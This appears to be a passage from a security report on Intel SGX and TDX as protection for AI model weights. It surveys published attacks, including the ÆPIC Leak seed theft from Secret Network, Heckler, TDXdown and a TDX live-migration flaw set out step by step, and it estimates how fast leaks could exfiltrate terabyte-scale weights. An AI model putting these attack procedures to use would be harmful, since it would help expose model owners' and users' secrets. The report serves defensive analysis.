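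The researchers then looked up when popular computer makers released a BIOS that fixed each of six common SGX flaws. Makers took almost two months after public disclosure, but the delay varied a lot between products. Some had the fix before the flaw became public, while others got it several months later or never.

Developers who require patched machines therefore shut out many users, at least for a while. If they accept unpatched machines, they may send secrets to one that anyone can attack with published methods. The researchers demonstrated this risk by attacking two systems in use.

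### Secret Network and ÆPIC Leak

Anyone who has the master key that Secret Network's enclaves share, called the consensus seed, can decrypt every private transaction since the chain began.

ÆPIC Leak became public on 9 August 2022, along with attack code. Two months later, Intel's attestation service still rated vulnerable machines as trusted. The researchers bought one of these machines, and SGX.Fail reports that cheap models were easy to find. They joined the network by following its ordinary instructions. Their enclave received the seed and sealed it to disk, and they used ÆPIC Leak to read the seed while the enclave was unsealing it. To prove they had the seed, they signed a message with a key derived from it, then destroyed their copies of the main network's private keys.

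The researchers confirmed the problem on 1 October and told Secret's developers, who stopped all new registrations three days later by revoking their own identifier with Intel's attestation service. New machines could then no longer get the signed report they needed to join. In November the developers readmitted processor types without the flaw. Patched machines of the affected types could return after Intel's TCB recovery.

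These measures could not remove copies of the seed from machines that already had them. Anyone who had registered a vulnerable machine before the freeze still had a sealed copy on disk and could extract the seed without contacting the network again. Secret's developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered by then were potentially vulnerable. That estimate could miss a careful attacker, because the researchers found a way to get a sealed copy without leaving a record on the blockchain. Secret was working on a way to change the seed but did not have one yet.

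The attack threatened the privacy of transactions but generally not users' money. SGX.Fail credits Secret with warning users that they would lose their privacy if SGX were broken. But Secret's documentation had also described such breaks as theoretical or as needing a laboratory, which was already hard to defend after Foreshadow and CacheOut. The researchers recommend that projects like Secret prepare for the next recovery, for example by automatically freezing registration whenever someone publishes a new flaw.

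Model weights would be in the same position as the seed. After an attack is disclosed, a developer can stop sending weights to unpatched machines, but can't retrieve a sealed copy already on a host whose operator chooses not to patch.

### PowerDVD and Foreshadow

CyberLink's PowerDVD, which plays Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on computers, used SGX to hide the keys that decrypt the discs. Requiring SGX already excluded many computers, and few people will install a new BIOS to watch a film. CyberLink therefore accepted machines that Intel's attestation service rated as out of date.

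The researchers ran PowerDVD on a computer with an unpatched Core i7-6820HQ processor and used Foreshadow to extract the machine's attestation keys. They could then sign their own attestations and run CyberLink's enclaves outside SGX, where they could study the code. They used an altered copy of an enclave to request disc keys from CyberLink's service, which could not distinguish the copy from a real enclave and sent the keys. Anyone with these keys could play the discs without SGX.

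Intel had released its fix for Foreshadow in 2018, so this weakness stayed open because CyberLink accepted out-of-date machines, not because of Intel's timetable. The SgxPectre paper had advised developers to reject such machines, but SGX.Fail expected CyberLink to keep accepting them because the company couldn't make its customers update.

### From private report to enforcement

The table gives the main dates for four attacks that exposed attestation or sealing keys. The last column shows when unpatched machines began to fail ordinary attestation checks.

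| Attack | Private report | Public disclosure | Microcode | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | 3 and 23 January 2018 | 14 August 2018 | Before disclosure | No date in Intel's advisory |
| SGAxe | October 2019 (as CacheOut) | June 2020 | June 2020 | About a month after disclosure |
| ÆPIC Leak | December 2021 | 9 August 2022 | August 2022 | 29 November 2022 for some machines, January 2023 for others |
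| Downfall | August 2022 | 8 August 2023 | August 2023 | 19 September 2023 |

Intel had released the microcode against Foreshadow with an earlier advisory, according to its *Q3 2018 Speculative Execution Side Channel Update* (2018). SGAxe relied on CacheOut, for which Intel had published an advisory in January 2020, according to its *IPAS Security Advisories for June 2020* (2020). The Hacker News reports that computer makers received microcode that January and later passed it on in BIOS updates. But SGAxe still worked on a fully updated machine.

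Intel's *2022.2 IPU* (2022) listed a TCB recovery for ÆPIC Leak only as "planned". According to SGX.Fail, Intel had scheduled it for 7 March 2023, seven months after disclosure, and brought it forward after hearing from the researchers. Popular servers and desktops still weren't covered until January 2023. Intel moved faster after Downfall. Verifiers could identify patched machines from 22 August 2023, and unpatched machines began failing attestation four weeks later.

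Attackers who learned of these flaws from the public disclosure had six weeks to use Downfall against a service that followed Intel's default schedule, and at least 16 weeks to use ÆPIC Leak. Anyone who discovered a flaw independently, as two teams did with Foreshadow, had longer.

### A year's grace by default

Under EPID, Intel's attestation service checked every quote and applied the same update deadline to everyone. Intel says it allowed time for updates because service providers often didn't control the machines. Marking every unpatched computer as out of date on the day of disclosure would have cut off many users. But some software companies wanted more time, and others wanted none.

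DCAP lets the verifier choose which version of Intel's verification data to use. Intel publishes new data when it discloses a flaw, but verifiers have to request this "early" version. Otherwise they get the "standard" version, which lagged by six weeks for Downfall. *Act now*, an article by Beekman (2025) for the security company Fortanix, gives longer lags of six months for the March 2024 recovery and twelve months for the November 2024 recovery.

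Intel's policy is now to add a fix to the standard verification data twelve months after releasing it. The fix for Indirect Target Selection came out on 13 May 2025 and entered the standard data on 13 May 2026. During that year, although the flaw was public, a verifier using the default data could accept an Ice Lake server without the fix as up to date. By May 2026, Intel had begun two more recoveries, one of them only for TDX, that the standard data didn't yet include.

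Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel writes in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* that the changes are meant to give customers more choice and flexibility. This makes sense for a cloud company that has to restart thousands of servers without interrupting its customers. It is a poor default for a customer who doesn't trust the host, because the host can leave a known flaw unpatched for up to a year without failing attestation.

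Until April 2025, even a strict verifier could have trouble avoiding this. Intel signed both the older and newer versions of the data, and both were valid. According to Beekman, a verifier that relied only on Intel's signature couldn't tell them apart, so it might receive the older version without noticing. Fortanix raised the problem in September 2024. Intel now also publishes a signed list of version numbers, but verifiers have to change their software to check it. Fortanix sells products that check the list, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but Intel's decision to add the list suggests the complaint was sound.

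Verifiers can also set their own limits. Under a sample policy from Intel, a verifier accepts an out-of-date machine until its patch level is seven months old. A developer who releases valuable secrets to a few chosen servers can be much stricter by using the early data and refusing every machine that lacks a fix.

Intel can act faster against a single stolen key, but only if it knows which key was stolen, and a thief may keep the theft secret. The TEE.fail researchers ran a bot that signed fake attestations with a genuine key, and in November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists to block that key. This protected only verifiers that downloaded the new lists. The researchers' own sample tool kept accepting the fake attestations because it used a stored copy of the old list.

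### Root keys that Intel cannot replace

TCB recovery works only while a chip's root keys stay secret. Intel burns these keys into the chip during manufacture, and nobody can change them afterwards.

In August 2024 Mark Ermolov, a researcher at Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted the root provisioning key and the root sealing key from a Gemini Lake chip, a low-cost processor for small computers. The keys were still encrypted. Lauverjat explains in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* that the Global Wrapping Key protects them. This key is built into the chip's circuitry and is the same in all chips made from the same manufacturing mask. Lauverjat, who works for Mithril Security, which has sold SGX products for AI, concluded that the encrypted root keys were useless to an attacker, but warned that someone who also found the wrapping key could forge attestations.

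On 31 March 2026 Ermolov announced that he had extracted the wrapping key too. An attacker with the wrapping key and a chip's encrypted root keys can decrypt the root keys and use them to work out that chip's sealing and attestation keys. Another microcode update would probably not help, because the attacker could repeat the calculation with the new version number. Each chip has its own root keys, so an attacker has to extract those from every target, but many chips share the same wrapping key.

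In a notice dated 8 April, Intel (2026) described this attack as an extension of earlier research. The attack needs physical access to a machine that lacks existing fixes, some for flaws known since 2017. The manufacturer must also have failed to write-protect the machine's firmware settings. Intel lists only Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh as affected and says TDX is not affected. It tells manufacturers to configure their machines properly and owners to install all updates.

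This advice can prevent further thefts from honest owners' machines, but it can't make a stolen key secret again, and an owner who wants to extract the keys has no reason to follow it. Lauverjat had expected Intel to revoke the affected processors if the weakness ever became exploitable, so that verifiers would reject them automatically. Intel's notice did not announce a revocation. It promised only that the attestation data for these chips would refer to an updated security advisory. Intel stops giving chips any positive attestation result after their servicing lifetime ends, so verifiers with current data will eventually reject them.

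Intel responded to the 2024 announcement by arguing that an old budget processor has no bearing on current servers, and heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* called its arguments understandable. Nobody has shown the same extraction on a Xeon. If someone did, Intel would again be unable to replace the keys fused into the chip. Verifiers would then have to either reject a server that might have cost thousands of dollars or accept that its attestations could be forgeries.

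### Intel's own account

In its annual Platform Security Report, Intel (2026) presents its record as better than AMD's. By Intel's count, it reported 31 vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware from 2023 to 2025 and found 26 of them itself, while AMD reported 55 and found 36 itself. The report also describes outside reviews of TDX, including a nine-month evaluation with Google before TDX was released and a 2024 study with Microsoft of 29 possible lines of attack.

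The figures come from public vulnerability reports, but Intel chose the categories. The counts also depend on how hard people look for flaws and how each company divides them up, so a lower number doesn't necessarily mean a safer product. A count of firmware flaws also leaves out many of the hardware flaws that have damaged SGX the most.

Intel also claims to have had no vulnerabilities since 2023 in the component that encrypts memory, compared with 85 for AMD. Intel considers physical attacks out of scope, so its count leaves out WireTap and TEE.fail, which exploited the repeated ciphertexts this component produces.

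## Intel's move from SGX to TDX and the attacks on TDX

Intel has withdrawn SGX in stages, first dropping it from personal computer processors with the 11th and 12th Core generations. CyberLink's PowerDVD relied on SGX to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, so people could not play those discs on computers with the new chips.

Intel said in an undated support page that there were "currently no plans to deprecate" SGX on its Xeon Scalable server processors. The page linked to an Intel post about how customers used SGX. The University of California, San Francisco, used an SGX-based service to test AI software for medical devices on several organisations' patient data. The service kept the patients' records private and protected the AI model from copying. In June 2026, Intel's *Computex 2026 Data Center Group Press Deck* (2026) still advertised "market leading" SGX and TDX on the new Xeon 6+ chips.

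Four months later, on 9 October 2026, Intel announced that Diamond Rapids would be the last generation of Xeon processors with SGX. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. Diamond Rapids isn't on sale yet. *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo* (Roach, 2026) describes a working server at a supercomputing show in November and gives 2027 as the launch year.

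According to LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026), Intel presents the move from SGX to TDX as an adaptation to how customers use the cloud. LeMagIT takes it as an implicit admission that AMD's choice to protect whole virtual machines was better for hosting companies. Antipov's *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The End of the SGX Era", 2026) explains that developers have to adapt their programs for SGX and decide which parts to protect. That is reasonable for a small, critical component but a burden across thousands of virtual servers. TDX runs existing software with little change. Microsoft, Google, IBM and Alibaba already offer it in their clouds, which Antipov names as one of Intel's main arguments for ending SGX.

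These reasons concern convenience rather than the attacks. TDX would have been a weak defense against the attacks anyway, because it uses the same memory encryption as SGX does on servers and relies on an SGX enclave to sign its attestations.

### Trust domains and the TDX module

Intel promises that its Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) will isolate protected virtual machines, called trust domains, from the cloud host, the hypervisor, the host's management software and other virtual machines. Each trust domain contains its own operating system and applications. Intel lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as supporting TDX.

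The hypervisor still provides memory and processor time, but it can't manage a trust domain directly. It has to send requests to the TDX module, a piece of Intel software that runs in a special processor mode and in memory that the host can't read. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, describe how the hypervisor and the module set up a trust domain:

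1. When the server starts, the processor checks how the machine's memory is configured. Intel's loader programs then verify the TDX module and load it.
2. The hypervisor asks the module to create a trust domain. The module gives the memory encryption engine a key for that trust domain alone.
3. The hypervisor hands over pages of memory. The module fills them with the guest's starting contents, enters them in page tables that the host can't change, and adds the contents to a measurement.
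4. The hypervisor asks the module to finalise the measurement, and the trust domain can start.

TDX's protected page tables are its biggest improvement on SGX. Foreshadow and Load Value Injection both relied on changing page tables that an enclave shared with its host. Separate encryption keys also help, since SGX uses one key for all the enclaves on a machine.

For attestation, the trust domain requests a local report on the platform and the software it started with. An SGX enclave called the TD quoting enclave signs this report to make a quote. Cheng and Ozga (2023) therefore count SGX attestation enclaves among the parts a TDX user must trust. TEE.fail showed that keys stolen from Intel's SGX enclaves could sign false TDX quotes.

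A Xeon without SGX can't run this enclave, so Intel will have to protect the attestation key another way after Diamond Rapids. Antipov reports that Intel is improving TDX attestation and adding post-quantum cryptography. The replacement will still have to guard a signing key or something equivalent, and a flaw that exposed it would let an attacker forge quotes for trust domains that don't exist.

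TDX may also suit AI developers better because large models run mostly on graphics cards and other accelerators. According to Intel, TDX protects data on the main processor, the accelerator's own TEE protects data on the accelerator, and an extension called TDX Connect protects data moving between the two. Xeon 6 supports TDX Connect, and Nvidia planned to support the underlying standard on its Blackwell cards. Protecting weights this way relies on Nvidia's security as well as Intel's.

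### A small enclave or a whole operating system

Intel describes SGX as having "the smallest trust boundary" of its confidential computing products. An SGX developer can put a few thousand lines of code in an enclave and treat everything else on the machine as hostile. A TDX customer has to trust the TDX module and a complete guest operating system, with its drivers, libraries and network services. If an intruder takes over a program with administrator rights inside the trust domain, the hardware treats the intruder as part of the protected guest.

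| | SGX on servers | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer protects | Part of a program | A whole virtual machine |
| Intel software to trust | Attestation enclaves | Attestation enclaves, TDX module and its loaders |
| Who manages the page tables for private memory | The host's operating system | The TDX module |
| Memory encryption key | One for all enclaves | One for each trust domain |
| Defence against single-stepping | AEX-Notify, which the enclave has to switch on | Built into the TDX module |
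| Caches shared with other software | Yes | Yes |
| Detection of old data restored by a device on the memory bus | No | No |

In practice the difference in size is often smaller than this suggests. Canary Bit's *Intel SGX vs TDX* calls moving older software into enclaves slow and error-prone, and systems such as Haven and Graphene-SGX avoided that work by putting much of an operating system inside the enclave. Trust domains, meanwhile, can be made smaller. Intel points out that one can be a specialised virtual machine with a lightweight operating system. An AI developer could build one that only runs a model and accepts no remote logins, which would leave an intruder much less to attack.

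Antipov warns that organisations that use SGX to verify one particular component will have to redesign their protection and check that TDX still meets their requirements. An SGX enclave's measurement can identify a single short program, whereas a trust domain's attestation covers far more code, so the customer has much more to review before trusting it.

### Heckler

The guest operating system is a new target for a hostile host. *Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara et al., 2024) showed that a malicious hypervisor could break into trust domains by sending them carefully timed interrupts.

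A virtual machine has to accept some interrupts from its host, since devices use them to signal that data is ready. On Intel processors, Linux also uses one interrupt number to let older, 32-bit programs request a service from the operating system. The program puts the number of the service in a register, triggers the interrupt and then reads the result from the same register. Linux was written as if only a program inside the virtual machine would trigger this interrupt.

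The hypervisor could trigger it from outside. Suppose a login program has just checked a password and the register contains 0, meaning the password was wrong. If the interrupt arrives then, Linux treats the 0 as a request for a service and replaces it with that service's result. The login program continues with a nonzero value and lets the attacker in. Schlüter and colleagues used this method to bypass the password checks in OpenSSH, a program for remote logins, and sudo, which grants administrator rights. The attack worked on both TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

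The attacker must control the hypervisor and know when the program reaches the right instruction. Page faults provided the timing. After a successful login, the attacker can read whatever the trust domain's administrator can read, including model weights in memory, without breaking any encryption.

Linux developers fixed the flaw by changing the guest kernel so that it no longer treats this interrupt as a program's request when it comes from the host. Customers had to install the new kernel in their own virtual machines. An up-to-date processor and TDX module would not protect a trust domain with an old kernel, so customers also have to check the kernel's measurement during attestation.

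### Page faults and caches

Although the TDX module manages the private page tables, the hypervisor can still learn which pages a trust domain uses. The hypervisor sometimes legitimately needs to change the memory it has given the trust domain, so it can have the module block a range of pages. If the trust domain touches a blocked page, the hypervisor is notified of the fault and can have the module unblock the page. By repeating this, a malicious host gets much the same record of page accesses as in the page-fault attacks on SGX.

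*Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel*, a post on the forum of Flashbots, an Ethereum software developer, suggests removing these requests or limiting them to memory that the trust domain shares with the host. A trust domain could then refuse to give memory back, but TDX has never guaranteed that the machine will remain available. Cloud companies would probably like this less, since they need to reclaim memory from customers who misbehave.

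The host can get finer detail from the caches. *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) showed that the host could time an ordinary instruction that flushes one line from the cache. The flush takes a different amount of time if the line is there, so the host can tell whether the trust domain has used it recently. Earlier attacks of this type worked only on memory that the attacker and the victim shared, but on TDX the method works on any address in the trust domain's memory.

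Rauscher and colleagues recovered a full AES key after observing 8,986 encryptions. The program they attacked used lookup tables, which careful developers avoid because of such attacks, so the result doesn't mean that every AES key in a trust domain is at risk.

A language model in a trust domain can also leak its users' prompts, because the software that splits a prompt into word fragments accesses different parts of memory depending on the text. A host that records these accesses can recover a prompt from a single run.

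### Single-stepping a trust domain

SGX originally had no defence against single-stepping, but Intel gave TDX one from the start. When an interrupt stops a trust domain, the TDX module gets control before the hypervisor does and estimates whether the trust domain has made enough progress since the last interrupt. If it hasn't, the module switches to a prevention mode and lets the trust domain execute a random number of additional instructions before returning control to the hypervisor.

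In 2023, Wilke and colleagues considered this design more principled than AEX-Notify, which had to work within the limits of SGX. AMD's SEV has no trusted software between the hypervisor and the virtual machine that could do the same job. But Wilke later helped find a flaw in the TDX design.

The resulting attack, *TDXdown* (2024), assumes an attacker who controls the hypervisor. The TDX module used elapsed time to estimate progress, so the attackers lowered the processor's clock speed. An interval long enough to pass the module's check then contained a single instruction, and the module did not switch to prevention mode. The attackers also had to recognise interrupts that arrived before any instruction had finished. SGX-Step does this with a page-table bit that the host can't read in TDX, so they monitored the cache that holds the trust domain's instructions instead.

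A second attack in the same paper, StumbleStepping, exploits the prevention mode. In that mode the module returns to the trust domain once for each instruction, and every return leaves a trace in the cache. By counting the traces, the attacker learns how many instructions ran, even though the module chooses that number at random. Counting is less precise than single-stepping, but it was enough to attack the wolfSSL cryptographic library, which did not always execute the same number of instructions. Both attacks worked on the newest TDX processors of the time.

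Intel replaced TDX's defence against single-stepping in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module. *Improving Side-Channel Protections for Intel TDX*, a talk about the update, reports that outside researchers and Intel's own had separately found two ways around the old defence. According to *TDXploit* (Rauscher et al., 2025), the update stopped every single-stepping attack then known, but new techniques developed for the paper made single-stepping possible again. Rauscher and colleagues combined single-stepping with their cache attack to steal the secret used to generate one-time login codes, and they needed to observe the program using it only once. They concluded that TDX needs further defences against both kinds of attack.

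TDX has an advantage over AEX-Notify because Intel can change the TDX module's defence without asking customers to rebuild their software. So far, however, researchers have broken each version of the defence once they examined it closely. Code that handles keys in a trust domain still needs to be constant-time, as it does in an enclave.

### Google's reviews

Google sells TDX virtual machines and has twice reviewed the technology with Intel's help. The first review (Google, 2023) covered transient execution, corrupted memory and attestation, among other topics. Cohen and Eads (2023) said in their talk *Securing the Unseen* that this review and an earlier one of AMD's SEV-SNP had found a total of more than 30 vulnerabilities and other confirmed issues. Intel and AMD had given the reviewers design documents and source code.

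In the second review, in 2025, Swidowski and colleagues focused on version 1.5 of the TDX module. It had gained 34,862 lines of code since version 1.0, mainly to support virtual machines inside trust domains and live migration, which moves a running trust domain from one server to another. The team tested attacks on a real TDX machine and used Google's Gemini model to help analyse the code. They found five vulnerabilities, one of which gave a malicious host complete access to a trust domain.

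That flaw, which Intel rated 7.9 out of 10 for severity, was in live migration. Cloud companies use migration to repair or update a server without stopping their customers' work. The TDX module encrypts the trust domain's memory and settings, and the hypervisor carries the encrypted data to the new machine. One of the settings is debug mode, which gives the hypervisor access to the memory. The module does not allow debug mode and migration together.

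The attack takes place after a customer has checked the attestation and sent its secrets:

1. The host starts to migrate the trust domain. The module on the receiving machine imports the settings in several parts and checks that debug mode is off.
2. The host interrupts the import and asks the module to set up the same trust domain as if it were new, with debug mode on and another setting deliberately wrong.
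3. The module switches debug mode on, then finds the wrong setting and reports an error. It does not switch debug mode off again.
4. The host resumes the import. The module doesn't recheck the settings it has already imported, so debug mode stays on.

The host can now read the key that protects the migrated data and decrypt the trust domain's memory. It can use one machine as both source and destination, start a migration without completing it, and keep copying memory from the original trust domain while that domain runs. Swidowski and colleagues stole the key on a single machine. A developer's model weights would have been exposed along with any other data the trust domain kept in the main processor's memory.

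DDRop also switched on debug mode, but it needed a device inside the server, while the migration flaw needed only control of the hypervisor, which TDX is designed to withstand. Intel fixed the flaw by adding an internal state that prevents the host from starting a fresh setup during an import. Trust domains with migration disabled were never vulnerable, and the attestation report shows this setting. A developer who doesn't need migration can therefore refuse to send secrets to any trust domain that allows it.

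The other four flaws scored between 4.1 and 4.4 and exposed memory belonging to the TDX module. In one, a hypervisor could read up to 8 kilobytes past the end of a buffer by supplying malformed migration data. These bytes included addresses and a secret value that protect the module against other attacks, so the flaw would have been useful mainly alongside another bug.

The remaining three were transient-execution flaws similar to the first variant of Spectre. A malicious trust domain could use one of them to read the module's memory one bit at a time, so another customer of the same host might have been able to exploit it. The other two required control of the hypervisor. One of these revealed whether a chosen byte was zero, which can help an attacker reconstruct a cryptographic key. Intel fixed all three by setting variables to safe values and adding instructions that make the processor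 wait for a check to finish.

Google found no sign that anyone had exploited the five flaws against its customers. The review did not cover the SGX quoting enclave or attacks that reveal which memory a trust domain uses. The team also could not examine the code that checks the memory configuration when the server starts, because Intel did not make it available. The team described it as "undocumented, closed source, and complex".

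Intel supplied the repaired modules between September and December 2025, and Google and Intel planned to disclose the flaws on 10 February 2026. The TCB recovery began only after that date. Intel's policy is to wait twelve months before its standard verification data requires a fix, so a customer who uses that data could accept an unpatched host until about February 2027. A host operator who wanted to use the migration attack could leave the old module in place.

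### Flaws in Xeon 6

Intel has also had to fix flaws in the processors that run the TDX module. In August 2025, Intel (2025) disclosed high-severity flaws in some Xeon 6 processors when they used SGX or TDX. One allowed writes outside the intended area of memory, and the flaws might have let an attacker gain greater privileges. A year later, Intel (2026) disclosed another high-severity flaw in Xeon 6, specific to TDX. The processor mishandled overlaps between protected ranges of memory. An attacker could exploit this only by controlling system management mode, a highly privileged mode that the machine's firmware uses.

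On the same day, Intel disclosed a medium-severity flaw that could leak information because some part of a Xeon 6 processor with TDX did not restrict access finely enough. Intel released microcode for all of these flaws. Intel's advisories contain no reports of anyone extracting a key or a customer's data, but TDX is supposed to withstand the attack through system management mode, since Intel's threat model treats both the BIOS and that mode as potentially hostile.

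## Leakage rates and the size of frontier model weights

Many attacks on SGX recover only a few bytes or kilobytes per second, while the weights of a frontier model can take up a terabyte. These attacks are therefore a poor way to copy the weights directly, but they are fast enough to steal the key that decrypts them. An attacker who has that key and the encrypted file can decrypt the weights outside the enclave.

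### How long a terabyte takes

The leading AI companies don't usually publish the size of their models, but other developers have released models with about a trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from 2025, is one of them. At one byte per parameter, a common storage format, a trillion parameters fill 1 terabyte. The time an attacker needs to copy them is

time = size / (rate × number of machines leaking different parts)

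At 1 kilobyte per second, one machine leaks 1 terabyte in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. A thousand machines take about 12 days. A single machine leaks a 32-byte key in about 0.03 seconds.

The leak rate protects weights on a single machine, because the model would be worthless after 32 years. It offers less protection against a cloud host that serves a popular model. The host may well have a thousand machines, and could extract the weights in 12 days by taking a different part from each. An intruder would have to break into all of the machines and stay unnoticed for those 12 days.

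The 12-day figure assumes the attacker can assign each machine a different part of the file. If the machines leak pieces at random, they increasingly collect pieces the attacker already has. After enough readings to cover the file t times, the expected share still missing is e^(−t). Getting 99% of the file takes 4.6 times as many readings, so the attack takes 53 days instead of 12. The attacker also has to work out where each piece belongs.

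### Measured rates

Each rate below comes from the paper on that attack, except the rates for ZombieLoad and Medusa, which van Schaik and colleagues give for comparison with CacheOut. Medusa is a variant of ZombieLoad that samples data during fast memory copies. The last column applies each rate to one machine and ignores errors and gaps.

| Attack and target | Bytes per second | Does the attacker choose what leaks? | Time for 1 terabyte |
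|---|---|---|---|
| ZombieLoad, after Intel's first fixes | 0.1 | No | 317,000 years |
| SgxPectre, enclave registers | 0.15 | Yes | 209,000 years |
| Downfall, sealing key in an enclave | 0.4 | No, only when to sample | 79,000 years |
| Medusa, operating system data | 12 | No | 2,600 years |
| CacheOut, enclave | 25 | Yes, page and byte | 1,300 years |
| Load Value Injection, test enclave | 71 | Yes | 450 years |
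| ÆPIC Leak, enclave, 7.8% errors | 335 | Page and cache line | 95 years |
| ÆPIC Leak, enclave, 16% errors | 1,760 | Page and cache line | 18 years |
| CacheOut, ordinary program, peak | 2,918 | Position within a page | 11 years |

The researchers used different processors and measured leakage in different ways, so small differences between their rates mean little. Even within one paper, the rate depends on which data counts as useful. When van Schaik and colleagues stole the weights of a small neural network from an ordinary program, they collected about 17 kilobytes of raw data per second. They reported an actual throughput of 662 bytes per second, but recovered correct weights at only about 36 bytes per second. At 36 bytes per second, stealing a terabyte would take almost 900 years.

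These rates are also not upper limits. Most of the researchers wanted only a short demonstration or a key, which may be only 16 bytes, so they had little reason to make the attack faster.

Battering RAM and the migration flaw in TDX don't belong in the table because they gave attackers decrypted memory directly, so they didn't have to infer each byte from cache timing. At 100 megabytes per second, far below the speed of server memory, reading a terabyte takes less than three hours, so the size of the weights would offer little protection against such attacks.

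### Errors, gaps and rough copies

A company doesn't normally change a model's weights while the model is in service, so an attacker can read them repeatedly and combine the results. This helps, but less than one might expect. In the CacheOut test on an enclave, one pass recovered 36% of a picture on average. If each pass had missed bytes purely at random, five passes would have recovered

1 − 0.64^5 = 89%

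but they recovered only 71%. Some bytes were evidently harder to read than others. Borrello and colleagues found something similar with ÆPIC Leak, where ten times as many repetitions only halved the error rate. Repetition also can't recover the 62.5% of each page that ÆPIC Leak is unable to read directly.

It is hard to say how accurate a stolen copy of a model has to be. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which one to five wrong values among about 10 million made a neural network useless. Those researchers searched for the most damaging values to change, and random errors usually do much less harm. Still, an error rate of 7.8% would leave tens of billions of wrong bytes in a terabyte, which would probably ruin a model unless the thief repaired it.

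Some errors in stolen weights are easy to repair. For example, an error in a two-byte weight can turn 0.01 into an enormous number, which a thief can spot and replace. CacheOut reports that repairs of this kind raised the share of weights identified from 63% to as much as 96%. A thief with a large computing budget could also train the damaged model further, which would probably cost much less than training a new one.

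### HyperTheft

HyperTheft uses repeated ciphertexts to produce different weights that function like the originals, rather than trying to read the original weights individually. WireTap and TEE.fail later exploited repeated ciphertexts to steal keys.

The attacker watches a protected network run once and records, for each memory address, whether each write produces the same ciphertext as the previous one. The weights are already in memory and don't change during the run, so the repeats come from intermediate results. Repeats are common because neural networks use functions that turn many different inputs into the same output. The popular ReLU function, for example, replaces every negative number with zero.

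A second neural network then converts this record into weights for a substitute model. Yuan and colleagues trained it on their own networks. In the handwritten-digit tests, they set aside two digits for the victim and built 28 two-way classification tasks from the other eight, so the second network had never seen the victim's task. The attacker needs to know only what type of input the victim accepts and whether it classifies inputs or predicts a number. Training took 30 rounds of 15 minutes each on one graphics card.

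On tasks with two classes, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the substitutes were right 77% to 97% of the time, compared with 90% to 98% for the original networks. Tasks with ten classes need at least ten recorded runs, one for each class. A small substitute was then right only 68% to 73% of the time, but a vote among 21 substitutes raised this to 91% to 94%.

The attacked models were small by current standards. ResNet-50, for example, has about 25 million parameters, so a trillion-parameter model is roughly 40,000 times larger. The closest to a language model was a Vision Transformer, which applies a similar design to images. Yuan and colleagues recovered only its attention layers and assumed the attacker already had the rest. They designed the tests around AMD's SEV, whose ciphertext a malicious host could read through software. They simulated the recordings for the smaller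 networks because the measuring tool didn't work with AMD's latest firmware.

HyperTheft is also limited by its design, which compresses each recording to 64 numbers before generating any weights. Together with what the second network learned in training, those numbers are enough to describe the boundary between two kinds of picture, but they can't hold what a trillion-parameter model has learned about language, programming and chemistry. The method therefore threatens small specialised models, such as a hospital's X-ray classifier, but isn't a practical way to copy a frontier model.

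A rough copy of a model's weights can still save an attacker work. An attacker who trained a new model from scratch on the victim's answers needed to ask at least 80% as many questions as the victim had training examples to match its performance. An attacker who started from HyperTheft's weights needed only about 15% as many. When attackers used the substitute models to judge whether an image had been in the victim's training set, they were right 57% to 66% of the time instead of 50%.

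On Intel servers, an attacker would need an interposer to see the ciphertext, because TDX returns zeros to outside software that tries to read it. The interposer would miss many writes, but this might not stop the attack, since Yuan and colleagues report good results even after discarding 63 of every 64 writes. Those losses were spread over the whole recording, though, and an interposer misses entire regions of memory. As a defence, they propose adding a little random noise to intermediate results before the network writes them to memory, so the values rarely repeat.

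### Weights from activation functions

A later attack on SGX, described in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025), recovers actual weights from a record of which memory pages an enclave accessed at each instruction. The matrix multiplications in a neural network run the same steps whatever the weights are, but the steps in the activation functions applied to the results may vary with the weights. The attack recovered all the weights and biases in a network's first layer with an average error below 1%, and some from deeper layers.

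A simplified example shows how this can work. Suppose part of a network takes one input x, calculates w × x + b and passes the result to a function that runs different code below −1, between −1 and 1, and above 1. The attacker changes x little by little and sees the enclave switch to different code at x = 0.2 and again at x = 0.6. This gives two equations:

0.2w + b = −1

0.6w + b = 1

Subtracting one from the other gives w = 5, and then b = −2. Each switching point takes only a few tries to find, because every try can halve the remaining range.

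The attack needed 20 queries for each weight. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has almost 17 million weights, so extracting them all would take more than 300 million queries, with the attacker tracing the enclave instruction by instruction during each one. Users of a language model also can't directly set the numbers that enter a layer. The attack is therefore impractical against a frontier model, and developers can prevent it by writing activation functions that run in constant time.

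### Most weights are in accelerator memory

The first SGX machines reserved 128 megabytes of memory for enclaves, so a 1-terabyte model would have been more than 7,000 times that size. An enclave could use more by moving encrypted pages in and out, but this was slow. Servers with several processors now offer up to a terabyte of enclave memory, but the model's weights would leave no room for the program or its working data.

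Speed is a greater obstacle, because a language model has to read every weight it uses each time it produces a word fragment. Accelerators such as graphics cards read their memory many times faster than a server processor does, so companies run large models mainly in accelerator memory.

One way to combine an accelerator with a TEE is to run the heavy calculations on unprotected graphics cards and keep only control of the process, or the most sensitive parts of the model, inside the TEE. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) calls this the mainstream approach, because TEEs that cover accelerators are still hard to get or secure. It also reports weaknesses in language-model versions that depend on precomputed noise.

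The other way is to use an accelerator with its own TEE. In a design NVIDIA published in March 2026, the weights stay encrypted until the processor's TEE and the graphics cards have passed attestation and a key server releases the decryption key. The processor's TEE checks the machine and receives the key, while the weights are on the cards most of the time.

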